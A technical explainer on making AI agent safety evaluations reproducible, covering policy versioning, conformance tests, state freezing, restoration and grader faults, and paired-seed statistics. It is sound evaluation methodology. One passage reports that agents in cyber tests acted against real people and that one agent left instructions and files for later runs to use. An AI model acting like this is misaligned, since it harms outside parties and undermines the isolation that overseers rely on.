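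Defaults and settings outside the file cause similar problems. A later version of τ-bench includes banking tasks in which the rules are a collection of documents that the agent has to search. According to Inspect Evals, a setting, which has a default, determines how the agent searches. An agent can follow only the rules it finds, so two testers with the same documents but different search settings may be testing different policies. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to create reproducible agent environments* promotes OpenShell, the company's software for confining agents, by claiming that one policy file gives identical controls every time, but it offers no test results to support this. It also describes an environment variable (a setting stored on the computer) that selects a policy file when the user's command doesn't name one, so the same command could apply different policies on two computers.

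The rule engine, the software that applies the rules, can also affect what gets blocked. Suppose a file first allows all email and then forbids email to outside addresses. Progent checks forbidding rules first, so it would block a message to an outside supplier. An engine that followed the first matching rule would allow it. Progent also blocks any call that no rule covers, while a more permissive engine might let it through. The engine's position in the system matters too. Developers can build Progent into the agent's software or run it as a proxy, a separate server between the agent and its tools. The proxy can't check calls to built-in tools that bypass it.

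Testers therefore need to record the effective policy, meaning the rules in force after the harness has read the included files, filled in the defaults and applied any overrides. At the start of each run, the harness should write out this policy in full in canonical format, hash it, and save both in the trace. It should also save the version of the rule engine and a hash of any code the rules use. All 400 runs under v1 should then have one hash and all 400 under v2 another. Comparing the two exported policies should show the one changed line, and an accidental override in one arm would appear as an extra difference.

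If the rules can change during a run, the harness has to save every version and the step at which it took effect. Progent's rules can change after any tool result. Shi and colleagues found that 6 per cent of the revisions widened the agent's permissions, and these revisions are the first to check after a leak.

### Testing the loaded policy

An exported policy is still only text. The engine may apply it wrongly, or a machine that the policy declares to be offline may still reach the internet. A conformance test checks what the software actually does. Before the experiment, the testers write a fixed list of tool calls with the expected answer to each, and send the calls to the loaded policy without running the model. The office agent's list might begin like this:

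| Tool call | Expected under v1 | Expected under v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Email to ann@example.com | allow | allow |
| Email to orders@supplier.test | allow | ask |
| One email to both addresses | allow | ask |
| Email to ann@example.com.supplier.test | allow | ask |
| Read a file | allow | allow |
| Delete a file | deny | deny |
| Open a web page | deny | deny |

The fourth call shows whether the engine wrongly treats any address containing "example.com" as internal. The sixth shows whether the default works, since neither file mentions deleting. The testers find any wrong answers before they pay for 800 runs. The test calls should take the same route as the agent's calls, or the test will miss tools that bypass a proxy.

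The list also needs calls that should succeed. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, left out CaMeL, a defence that keeps untrusted data from steering the agent, from one set of tests. CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each group of tasks. *AutoDojo* cites earlier tests of CaMeL on the same tasks, which found no successful attacks but no completed tasks either. A policy that blocks everything would produce the same scores, and it would pass a conformance test made up only of forbidden calls.

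Gerlach and Fischer (2026) ran a small test of this kind in *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents*. Their software lets an agent read the state of simulated medical devices and propose changes to them, but never carries the changes out. They submitted seven proposals, such as a new oxygen setting for a ventilator. The software accepted the three valid ones and rejected the other four, as expected. Gerlach and Fischer also counted attempts to operate a device and found none. A test of the office agent needs a similar check on outgoing mail, because a faulty engine could return "deny" and send the message anyway.

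Their software also ties each proposal to a policy version and checks the policy again before recording an approval. The office testers could do the same, so an approval given under an old policy doesn't carry over to a new one.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes writing rules by hand as error-prone, even though Progent comes with one tool that checks the types of values in the rules and another that finds overlapping conditions. Neither tool would reveal that the writer had forgotten the company's second email domain. A conformance test would, but only if someone had put an address from that domain on the test's list.

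### Policies that depend on earlier events

Single calls are not enough when the policy's answer depends on what happened before. Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, studied a policy called TRAP, which gives an agent one of six levels of authority, from 0 to 5. At each step it computes a readiness score

$$g = 0.5\,T + 0.3\,S - 0.2\,R$$

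from measures of trust (*T*), stability (*S*) and risk (*R*), each between 0 and 1. Each level corresponds to a range of scores. If the score drops by more than 0.10 in one step, the agent immediately moves down to the level that matches the new score, unless it is already at or below it. To move up one level, it needs a score at least 0.05 above the top of its current range three times in a row. Otherwise its level stays the same.

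Shihab and colleagues published the order of these steps, the starting values and every threshold. They ran TRAP and four other policies on the same 100 simulated sequences of trust, stability and risk, each with a disruption followed by a recovery. With a margin of 0.03 for moving up, the agent first regained some authority after an average of 9.18 steps of recovery, compared with 12.57 steps with a margin of 0.07. Raising the sudden-drop threshold from 0.05 to 0.15 did not change this time. A summary such as "authority rises slowly and falls quickly" would fit all these settings, so anyone repeating the experiment would need the exact values.

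The summary would also hide the fact that only a sudden drop lowers the level, so the agent can keep its authority through a slow decline, however low the score gets. When conditions worsened all at once, the agent had more authority than its score justified for an average of 0.8 of the disruption's 20 steps. When the same decline took ten steps, the average was 18.15 of the 20. A conformance test for such a policy has to include whole sequences of events, some of them gradual. The exported policy also has to include the current level and the count towards the next one, because two agents in identical conditions can be at levels 0 and 3 if their histories differ.

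Shihab and colleagues froze the files and published their SHA-256 hashes to protect the experiments from later changes. Four programs compare the files with the hashes, and 31 more checks test the files and reproduce results from the team's earlier study of the same policy. The team ran the slow-decline experiment after the freeze. They kept it outside the frozen directory and wrote down their predictions beforehand, so readers can tell it apart from the original work. One prediction, that the agent would keep excess authority for longer as the decline became more gradual, was wrong.

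TRAP is a useful example of how to specify and freeze a policy, but the experiments provide little evidence about how safely a real agent would behave under it, because the signals were synthetic, no language model took part, and the levels carried no actual permissions.

### Versions in agent benchmarks

Agent benchmarks are often less exact about versions. *AgentDojo* (2024) introduced 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes the same benchmark as having more than 900 combinations of tasks and attacks. An attack success rate "on AgentDojo" could refer to either set.

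AgentDojo numbers its task suites separately from the software that runs them. But the release notes collected in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo* list "Fix some issues in Benchmark v1.2" among the bug fixes in one software update, so testers should report both version numbers, and preferably a hash of the suite. They should also name the copy of AgentDojo they used. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, a modified version, fixes some bugs in the task suites, and Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* by default replaces the workspace suite with a larger one called "workspace_plus".

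Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* warns that 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known faults, including policy contradictions. Sierra, the company that developed τ-bench, has since applied many corrections from users to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. An old score and a new one may therefore come from different tasks, even if both are labelled τ-bench.

Gerlach and Fischer avoid this ambiguity by locking and hashing 32 files together, including the prompts, policies, scenarios and graders. If any file changes, the hash of the set no longer matches.

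### Rules that a model has to interpret

In τ-bench, the tools enforce some rules and leave others to the agent. If the agent tries to charge a payment method that isn't in the customer's profile, the tool returns an error. The number of free bags depends on the customer's membership and cabin, but the booking tool accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. The baggage rule exists only as text, which the agent has to read and apply correctly.

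A hash identifies a rule's wording but not how the model interprets it. An instruction not to send confidential files outside the company has the same hash whether or not the model treats a price list as confidential. The hash is still worth recording because the wording is the experimental treatment, and the experiment measures the agent's response to it. Similarly, researchers in a drug trial record the dose even though patients respond differently to the same tablet.

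On τ-bench, removing the airline rules lowered GPT-4o's score by 22.4 percentage points but GPT-3.5's by only 1.2. Yao and colleagues suggest that the weaker model couldn't process the complicated rules even when it had them. Both models had received the same document, so its wording can't explain the difference.

This defence of hashing works only if testers also record the model's version, since an updated model may respond differently to the same instruction. Prose has no canonical format, and no solver can tell whether two wordings will affect a model in the same way. So testers should treat any edit to a prompt, even a corrected comma, as a new version until they have run both wordings.

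They can also have the software enforce the most important rules. The office agent's approval rule already works this way, since the engine holds every outside email regardless of how the model interprets its instructions. The simulated approver still has to judge whether the attachment is private, so its prompt needs a hash too.

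## How is the starting state frozen, and how can the freeze be checked?

Before the office agent takes its first step, the supplier's request is in the inbox, the private contract is in the same folder as the delivery schedule, and the clock shows a Tuesday morning. These are part of the starting state, which must be the same in both arms and in any rerun.

To freeze the starting state, the testers save it once and begin every run from an identical copy. Files are easy to save, but much of the state may be elsewhere. *Belayer* (2026), which describes a system for recovering agents' environments after a crash, divides the state into files, running programs and external systems. The testers also have to control the clock, the random number generators and whatever the agent remembers from earlier sessions.

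### Files and running programs

Testers can pack the libraries, tools, harness and documents into a container image, a file system that any suitable computer can run as an isolated environment. An image's publisher can later give its name, such as office-env:latest, to a different build. Testers therefore pin the image by its hash, so they get either those exact contents or an error. Keeping only the instructions for building the image isn't enough, because a line such as "install the newest mail client" will produce a different image next year.

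An image contains no running programs. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a way to shut down idle agent environments and rebuild them later, and lists the conditions under which files alone are enough for the rebuild. Every action must run as a new process and finish completely. All lasting changes must go into designated folders. No action may rely on a background service, an open network connection or a live session from an earlier one. The office agent's mail server would break these conditions if it kept unsent messages in memory.

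Restoring only half of the state can leave files and running programs inconsistent with each other. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes agent frameworks that undo changes to files but leave a long-running program as it was, so the program's memory still reflects the undone changes. Restoring the program without the files causes the opposite mismatch.

A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and a full snapshot of one saves its memory along with its disk, so programs resume where they stopped. Similar tools exist for containers. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) uses one called CRIU to save a browser, including its memory, in the middle of a task. Restoring the browser closes its network connections, so it has to reopen them. The paper compares what the agent sees and the task's score before and after a restoration, but warns that these tests don't prove the two states are fully equivalent.

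Memory snapshots also copy the state of random number generators. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that virtual machines started from one snapshot may have generators in identical states. This is a security problem for cloud services because secret keys should be unpredictable, so some systems guard against it. According to *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021), Microsoft gives a virtual machine a new generation ID when it restores or clones the machine, but not when it pauses and resumes it. Programs can watch for a new ID and then draw fresh random numbers. If the testers start 400 runs from one snapshot, they may get the same random delays and failures in every run, or runs that all differ from the original, depending on the software inside.

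### Data, clocks and the outside world

The inbox and address book are probably stored in a database. A dump saves all their rows to a file, but not what the application holds in memory. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, ran into this problem with AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps, such as phone, email and payments. When they copied saved database files back into place, the software kept using its in-memory databases and reported no error. They noticed only because they compared hashes after the restoration. They didn't test AppWorld's own functions for saving and loading.

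Instead of storing the data, testers can generate it from a seed. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chung, Byun and colleagues, 2026) describes ten simulated websites with 1,800 tasks built this way. Each task's seed determines its user profiles, catalogues and messages, and the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. A seed takes up almost no space, but it reproduces the world only with the same version of the generating program, so testers should also save a hash of the generated data. Generated worlds are also tidier than real ones. Chung and colleagues note that theirs lack live updates, personalised recommendations and the correlations found in real data. A generated inbox, for example, might lack the near-identical contract drafts that lead to wrong attachments in a real office.

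If a task needs outside web pages, a local server can return recorded copies and give a fixed reply to any request that has no recording. Recorded replies from people are harder to reuse. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from their mistakes, resumes runs from saved states, but its simulated user responds to what the agent writes in the resumed run and never reuses recorded replies.

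Testers can restore only the systems they control. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets an agent return to an earlier point in its work. The software restores the files in the agent's workspace but can't undo network requests or calls to external services. A leakage test needs a simulated outside world anyway, so that any file the agent leaks stays inside the test. The office agent's mail goes to a simulated mail server, which the testers can copy along with the rest of the system.

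If the harness sets the simulated clock only at the start of a run, the clock will show later times in a slow run than in a fast one. The harness can instead advance the clock by a fixed amount at each step, but a program that waits for time to pass within a step may then hang.

Some agents also keep notes between sessions, and clearing only the conversation would leave any notes saved in files. In *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of agents' memory, each experimental condition starts with its own empty memory area. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compares agents that keep their experience with agents that start every task in a new session and a clean workspace, with no transcript, files or code from earlier tasks. If the office agent is supposed to have a memory, the testers can write one memory file and give every run a copy.

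### A fresh copy for every run

Once the starting state is saved, the harness creates a new environment for each run, loads the data, sets the clock and random number generators, and lets the agent work. It then saves the trace and the final state and destroys the environment. It doesn't clean up and reuse an old environment, because cleanup removes only the changes that someone anticipated.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) returns the phone to its home screen between training tasks because a complete reset takes several minutes, even though files and clipboard contents may carry over. These leftovers may be tolerable in training, but they make old runs hard to reproduce. *AndroidFlux* (2026) tried to recreate 80 errors made by phone-operating agents by replaying their recorded actions. In 15 cases the phone did not reach the original state, and leftovers from earlier tasks were a main reason.

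Such leftovers make results depend on the order of the runs, as *AlphaDiana* (2026) points out. Suppose the testers finish all 400 runs under v1 before starting v2, and the sent folder survives. The v2 agent then finds hundreds of old messages, some with private attachments, and may copy their style. Part of the difference between the two policies' results would come from the order. AlphaDiana, a system for running agent tests, has a strict mode that stops the run if an environment fails to start properly, so the agent doesn't continue in a half-prepared one.

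A new container doesn't separate two runs if they share a service outside it. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) showed this in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, using tasks from AgentDojo with fixed tool calls and no model. They added a local service that stored a value and could delay a change by up to a quarter of a second. Run A requested a change and ended, then run B started with fresh task data but used the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, A's change arrived after B had started and turned B's success into a failure. This happened in every pair with a delay. Giving each run its own storage area prevented these failures in all 200 pairs. Waiting for A's change to finish, then resetting the service and checking its value before B started, also prevented them all. A reset without the wait could have failed because A's change might have arrived afterwards.

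Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays to cause the problem, so the figure of 150 helps show how the problem arises, but not how often. They also reviewed the public documentation of ten agent tests. Eight clearly explained how they reset the environment or why they kept it, but only three gave clear evidence that one run could not affect another. Six didn't mention what happens to unfinished operations. One reviewer made all these judgements, and the private software may have safeguards that the documentation omits.

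An agent can also leave things behind deliberately. The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute covers cyber tests with open internet access in which agents acted against real people and organisations. According to Casheekar and Tangirala, the institute also reported that one agent left instructions and files that agents in later runs found and used.

### Copies that agree with one another and are still wrong

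Identical results from restored copies don't prove that the restoration works. Suppose the testers save the office halfway through a task, start five copies, carry out the same actions in each, and get the same result every time. Pakhomov and Nijkamp ran an experiment in which it would have been wrong to conclude from such results that the restoration worked.

The researchers used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the squares of a grid, such as a weekly plan of meals and venues, by calling tools to get the right values. The benchmark has no way to save a half-finished task, so they added one. They replaced the model with a script that contained the right answers and tried each square up to ten times if a tool failed. With no model involved, any difference between two runs had to come from the environment.

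The experiment tested 24 states from six subject areas. Each state had either 5 or 21 squares to fill and was saved either a third or two thirds of the way through. The benchmark can make tool calls fail at random, and the experiment used failure rates of 0.05 and 0.20. The software decides whether a call fails by taking the next number from a random generator that the whole program shares.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested the saved states with failures switched off. They built 108 distinct states for this check, and five restored copies of each had identical hashes. They also planted 45 small changes, such as an altered square, and the hashes revealed all of them. The hashes could not check the random number generator's position, because the saved states did not include it.

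Every draw moves the generator one place along its sequence. Suppose the sequence makes successive calls work, fail, work, work, work, work and fail. The uninterrupted live run makes four calls before the testers save the state, and its next three calls work, work and fail. A copy restored into a new process with the same seed restarts the sequence, so its next three calls work, fail and work. Five such copies would match one another but differ from the live run.

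In a seeded replication, Pakhomov and Nijkamp gave each state its own seed. The table shows how many of the 24 states differed in each comparison:

| Comparison | Failure rate 0.05 | Failure rate 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Two complete runs with the same seed | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and a state rebuilt by repeating all earlier actions | 0 | 0 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 | 0 |
| Live run and restored copy | 9 | 20 |
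| Live run and restored copy, with the generator's position saved | 0 | 0 |
| Final grades in any of these comparisons | 0 | 0 |

The counts of 9 and 20 are close to what two unrelated sequences would produce. Pakhomov and Nijkamp calculate that unrelated sequences would differ in about 45 and 84 per cent of states, and they observed differences in 38 and 83 per cent. The lower failure rate gave fewer differences because most calls succeed regardless of the draw.

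Comparing copies with each other can't reveal an omission they all share. To find it, testers need to compare a restored copy with the live run, or with a run rebuilt from the beginning. In an earlier experiment without seeds, five copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have alerted testers to a problem. Fixing the seed for reproducibility made the copies agree and hid the fault.

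The final grade never differed, because the script kept trying until it succeeded. Testers who compared only grades would have reported a perfect restoration. A model might react to a failed call differently from the script. If a file search fails, the office agent could give up or attach the whole folder. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test whether such differences change a model's behaviour.

The study covers only 24 states, all combinations of settings in one benchmark, and the team wrote the restoration software itself, so the results don't show how often other systems have this fault. Pakhomov and Nijkamp disclose that they added the runs with one seed per state, and the comparison among seeded copies, after seeing results with a single seed for all states. These late additions matter less than they would in a study of behaviour, because the cause of the fault is mechanical and they removed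 it with one change.

The same fault can affect a state saved before the agent has done anything. If the program that fills the office inbox draws names from the shared generator, the generator has already advanced when the testers save the state. They can save the generator's position too, or set a new seed after the set-up in every run, including the live one. Separate generators for the inbox and the tool failures also help. A separate process for each run helps too, because runs that share a generator change which numbers the others get.

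### How much has to match?

Two runs can get the same grade but leave different databases, or leave the same database even though the agent saw different outputs. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how much it matters which of these is compared. They took all 71 failed runs from an archive of 147 AppWorld runs by an agent built on GPT-4o, and reran the agent's code, unchanged, in a fresh copy of AppWorld.

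They replayed each run in two ways, with two attempts each. One way used the declared settings, including the seed 123. The other also reset the generator to 123 before every step. They accepted a replay if the printed output, the changes to the databases and the grader's verdict, with its counts of passed and failed tests, matched the archive in both attempts. They accepted 42 runs under the declared settings and 68 with the repeated resets. Looser comparisons narrowed the gap:

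| What had to match | Accepted under declared settings | Accepted with generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Most of the gap of 26 came from logins. When an agent logs in to an AppWorld app, it gets a token, a string of characters that identifies it in later requests. The software draws the token's expiry time at random. Under the declared settings, 25 replays stopped at the first difference in printed text, which was always in a token's expiry time. When Liu and Lu executed the remaining code in these runs, the databases and verdict matched the archive in 24, and one never finished. All 41 runs with at most one login request passed both under the declared settings and with the resets. Of the 30 runs with more than one login request, one passed under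 the declared settings and 27 passed with the resets.

The remaining gap comes from four runs in which the printed text and the verdict matched but the databases held different rows, including different password-reset codes, so comparing verdicts alone would not have revealed these differences.

The loosest comparison is not enough, because it can miss differences in the tokens a run generates. Only one run with many logins passed under both methods, and it had logged in 20 times but printed only its first token. Resetting the generator before each step and fixing the clock gave all 20 logins the same token, while the declared settings gave 20 different tokens. The printed text, databases and verdict still matched.

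Liu and Lu added a short program to the end of each replay. It logged out with the current token, then used the first token to read data and add to a playlist. When all the tokens were the same, logging out also cancelled the first one, and the app refused both requests. When they differed, the first token still worked and the playlist grew. The app kept its list of cancelled tokens in memory, so the comparison of database changes didn't cover it.

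To confirm the cause, Liu and Lu made the current token the same as the first one in both replays, and the app refused the requests. When they made the tokens differ in both replays, the app accepted the requests, although a technical fault spoiled one of the two repetitions. In the office, an old mail session that still works after a logout could allow a leak where an expired session would produce an error message.

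Some hidden differences are harmless. When Liu and Lu requested a password-reset code at the end of the same run, both replays returned the same response but stored different codes. Giving both replays the same generator state removed the difference, but either code would have worked equally well.

These numbers come from one archive, which used an early version of AppWorld, one harness and an old model. The 71 runs cover only 32 families of related tasks, and the token result comes from a single run. Liu and Lu found no discrepancies when they replayed 12 runs from a different benchmark. Their repeated resets aren't a general remedy, because they can make an app keep issuing the same token, which a real app should not do.

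### Graders that disturb the state

Running the grader can change what is exported afterwards. In Liu and Lu's version of AppWorld, the grader could leave parts of the software pointing to the input databases, which hold the data from before the agent's work. The export function saved whichever database the software was pointing to, so if Liu and Lu had exported after grading, ten of the 68 accepted runs would no longer have matched the archive. The agent's own databases were intact, and there was no sign that the grades were wrong. Liu and Lu fixed all ten by keeping a link to the agent's databases before grading and exporting from those. Saving the final state before the grader starts also avoids the problem.

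A similar side effect inflated success rates in Chen's *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026). τ-bench's grader works out the correct final state by resetting the database and carrying out a reference solution, and it doesn't restore the agent's version afterwards. Its verdict is correct, and τ-bench's own software doesn't read the database again. But Chen's harness graded each run separately after the session had ended, when the database already held the reference solution's result, so even an agent that only said goodbye passed the database check.

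Chen had saved the tool calls from all 4,320 runs and executed them again on clean databases. The tools' 33,402 responses matched the recorded ones exactly. The corrected success rate was 65.5 per cent, down from 94.3. Each of the four agents lost between 24 and 34 points, and the one with the highest original score fell to third place. In the office experiment, a fault like this could hide every leak, because the reference solution never sends a private file outside.

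Chen tests graders with a short list of checks. Grading must leave the state as it was, even if the grader crashes halfway. Grading a run twice must give the same verdict, and so must grading the runs in a different order. The reference solution must pass, and a run in which the agent does nothing must fail. Chen planted faults in the graders of three task collections, and the checks found 54 of the 57 that demonstrably changed a grader's behaviour. An agent that does nothing leaks nothing, so for a leakage test, the testers should also plant a leak and check that the grader finds it.

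A grader can also check the state too early. In Casheekar and Tangirala's experiment, grading at the end of the run missed all 150 delayed changes, while grading after they had finished recorded every one. If the office agent's mail server sends messages from a queue, the grader has to wait until the queue is empty or count the queued messages too.

### Checking the freeze

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose accepting a saved state only if five restored copies have identical hashes and grades, and a restored run also matches a separate live or rebuilt one. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) uses a check of this kind. Under a fixed script, five copies and one live run must all end in the same state with the same grade. The office testers could proceed as follows:

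1. Write a script of fixed tool calls that uses every tool, logs in and out, and sends an email to an outside address. Fixed calls keep the model's own variation out of the comparison.
2. Set up the office, run half the script and save everything, including the generator's position. Let the original continue to the end as the live run. Do the same with a state saved straight after the set-up, where the real runs will begin.
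3. Restore five copies in separate processes and run the rest of the script in each.
4. Compare the tool results, database rows, sent mail and generator positions before the grader starts, and compare the grades afterwards.
5. Alter one email in a saved copy and make sure that the comparison reveals it.
6. Have one run leave behind a marked file, a note in the agent's memory and a delayed email, and search for all three in the next run.
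7. Grade the planted leak and a do-nothing run twice each, and compare the state before and after.
8. Record every attempted restoration, including those that crashed or ran out of time.

What the testers may claim depends on what agreed:

| What agrees | What the testers may claim | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the restored states | Every run received the same saved data | Anything that nobody saved, such as the generator's position |
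| Restored copies with one another | Both arms began alike, as far as the script could reveal | The copies and the original |
| Grades of a restored copy and the live run | The script earns the same verdict from both | Tool results and database rows |
| Their final databases as well | The script leaves the same records behind | Login tokens and other state in memory |
| Every tool result and the generator's position as well | This script replays exactly | Anything the script never used |

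Agreement among the copies may be enough to compare v1 and v2. If both arms start from the same faulty copy, the comparison is still fair, but it applies to a slightly different office from the one in the write-up. The testers need the live run when they make a claim about the original, for example that a rule change would have prevented a particular leak.

None of these levels shows that a model would leak equally often from the restored state and the original. To test that, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they would tolerate, then run the agent many times from each state. If the true rate is 6 per cent in both cases and the runs are independent, they would need about 2,400 runs from each state for an 80 per cent chance of showing that the rates differ by less than two percentage points.

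## When do paired seeds make a comparison sharper?

Once every run starts from the same frozen office, the testers can also use the same random numbers under both policies. A seed that makes the third file search fail under v1 then makes it fail under v2 as well. One run under each policy with the same task and seed forms a pair, and the testers analyse the difference within each pair. Pairing can make a comparison much more precise without extra runs, but only if the two runs in a pair tend to turn out alike.

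### The variance of a difference

Let $A$ be the result of a run under v1, with 1 for an unsafe run and 0 for a safe one, and let $B$ be the result of its partner under v2. The variance of a result is its average squared distance from its mean. If the means are $a$ and $b$, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = E\big[\big((A-a)-(B-b)\big)^2\big]$$

where $E$ stands for the average. Multiplying out the square gives

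$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B) = \mathrm{Var}(A)+\mathrm{Var}(B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$$

where the covariance, $\mathrm{Cov}(A,B)$, is the average of $(A-a)(B-b)$. It is zero if the two results are unrelated and positive if unsafe runs under v1 tend to have unsafe partners under v2. The larger it is, the less the difference varies by chance. It can also be negative, and then pairing makes the comparison worse.

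Suppose the testers write a harder set of 400 tasks, in which private files lie closer to the ones the agent needs, and run one pair on each:

| | Unsafe under v2 | Safe under v2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe under v1 | 24 | 24 | 48 |
| Safe under v1 | 8 | 344 | 352 |
| Total | 32 | 368 | 400 |

The unsafe-action rate is 12 per cent under v1 and 8 per cent under v2, a difference of 4 percentage points. A result that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 has the variance $p(1-p)$, so the variances are 0.1056 and 0.0736. If the testers ignore the pairing, the standard error of the difference is

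$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1056+0.0736}{400}} = 0.021$$

or 2.1 points. To use the pairing, they need the covariance. Both runs were unsafe in 24 of 400 pairs, or 6 per cent, whereas unrelated results would both be unsafe in 0.12 × 0.08, or about 1 per cent. The covariance is the gap between these figures, 0.0504. Subtracting it twice reduces the variance of the difference from 0.1792 to 0.0784 and the standard error to 1.4 points.

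Without pairing, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from just below 0 to about 8 points, so v2 might make no difference. With pairing, it runs from 1.3 to 6.7 points. The testers would need more than 900 unpaired runs in each arm to get the same precision.

McNemar's test uses only the pairs that disagree. If the policies were equally safe, each of the 32 disagreeing pairs would be as likely to favour v1 as v2. The exact test gives the probability, *p*, that 32 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 24 to 8, in either direction. Here *p* is about 0.007. A standard test that ignored the pairing would give about 0.06.

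### What the task adds and what the seed adds

Two runs in a pair share a task and a seed, and each contributes to the covariance. Let $a_x$ and $b_x$ be the chances of an unsafe run on task $x$ under v1 and v2. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,B) = \mathrm{Cov}(a_x,b_x) + E_x\big[\mathrm{Cov}(A,B \mid x)\big]$$

The first term is positive if the tasks that are risky under v1 are also risky under v2. Testers get this benefit whenever both arms face the same tasks, even without shared seeds. The shared seed adds the second term, which is the covariance within each task, averaged over the tasks. It is positive if, for example, a failed search makes the agent more likely to attach a whole folder under both policies.

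With one pair per task, the testers can't separate the task's contribution to the covariance from the seed's. They can separate them by running v1 and v2 on each task with the same two seeds, then comparing matched pairs, where both runs have the same seed, with crossed pairs, where the seeds differ. Suppose both runs are unsafe in 24 of every 400 matched pairs and 20 of every 400 crossed pairs. The task then accounts for 0.0404 of the covariance and the seed for only 0.01. Pairing by task alone would give a standard error of 1.6 points, and using the same seed as well lowers it to 1.4.

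*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the variance in a similar way for more than 100,000 pairs of language models. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, while prediction noise comes from the different answers a model gives to the same question. On HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 questions, an unpaired comparison of typical models that score around 50 per cent can detect a difference of about 11 points, and a paired one about 8. If each model also answers every question many times and the researcher averages the results, a difference of 2 to 4 points can be detected.

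Wang found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. Pairing by question has therefore already removed much of the noise it can remove, and shared seeds or repeated runs might reduce most of the rest. His data come only from tests that score answers for correctness, so the relative sizes of the two kinds of noise could differ for rare unsafe actions.

Researchers who run simulations call the use of shared seeds *common random numbers*. For example, a bank comparing two ways of queueing can send the same simulated customers through both, with the same arrival times, so that a busy morning affects both. *Luck Is Not Skill* (Sakib, 2026) cites Kahn and Marshall (1953) for the technique and Glasserman and Yao (1992) for the point that its benefit depends on the covariance it creates. Ng and Jordan (2000) applied the idea to reinforcement learning in PEGASUS,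 a method that fixes the simulator's randomness while searching for a good strategy.

Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested shared seeds in a simulated economy whose participants learn. Sharing seeds narrowed confidence intervals and increased statistical power when outcomes with the same seed were positively correlated. Without such a correlation, the paired analysis was equivalent to an ordinary independent one.

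### Ten seeds are not ten tasks

If the testers had written only 40 tasks and run each with ten seeds, they would also have 400 pairs. But ten pairs from one task share its wording, files and temptations, so they carry less information than ten pairs from different tasks. If an approval rule prevents a leak on a task with one seed, it probably also prevents a leak on that task with several other seeds.

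Suppose the differences in two pairs from the same task have a correlation of $\rho$. With $N$ tasks and $K$ seeds per task, the variance of the average difference is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(A-B)}{NK}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

With ten seeds and a correlation of 0.3, the factor in brackets is 3.7. The standard error rises from 1.4 points to 2.7, so a difference of 4 points could easily be due to chance. McNemar's test would still give a p-value of 0.007, because it treats the 400 pairs as independent.

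The remedy is to average the differences within each task and treat the 40 averages as the data. If the averages have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{40}$. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for standard errors that account for both pairing and clusters of related results. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller for the finding that clustered standard errors can be more than three times as large as naive ones.

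The testers can also estimate the standard error by resampling whole tasks. They draw 40 tasks at random from their 40, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the difference. They repeat this thousands of times and use the spread of the results as the standard error. All runs of a task must stay together in each draw. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) applies the same rule to questions asked in several wordings. If the office testers made ten tasks from one contract by changing the names, the contract is the cluster and they should resample contracts.

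According to the formula, a fixed number of runs gives the sharpest comparison when it covers as many tasks as possible with one seed each. Extra seeds still help when tasks are hard to write. Even two seeds on a subset of tasks let the testers estimate how much of the covariance comes from the seed.

### Sharing the noise behind each token

A seed can also govern the model's choice of words. With the Gumbel method that SGLang uses for its seeded requests, the sampler picks the token $i$ with the largest value of

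$$\log p_i + g_i$$

where $p_i$ is the token's probability and $g_i$ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, give two models the same values of $g_i$ at every step.

Suppose one model gives "schedule" a probability of 0.6 and "folder" 0.4, and another gives them 0.7 and 0.3. The models pick the same word 54 per cent of the time with separate random numbers and 90 per cent of the time with shared ones. With shared numbers, whenever the first model picks "schedule", the second does too, because it gives that word a higher probability. The remaining 10 per cent, where they differ, corresponds to the gap between 0.6 and 0.7. Sharing random numbers doesn't change how often each model picks each word, so it doesn't change the expected difference in their scores.

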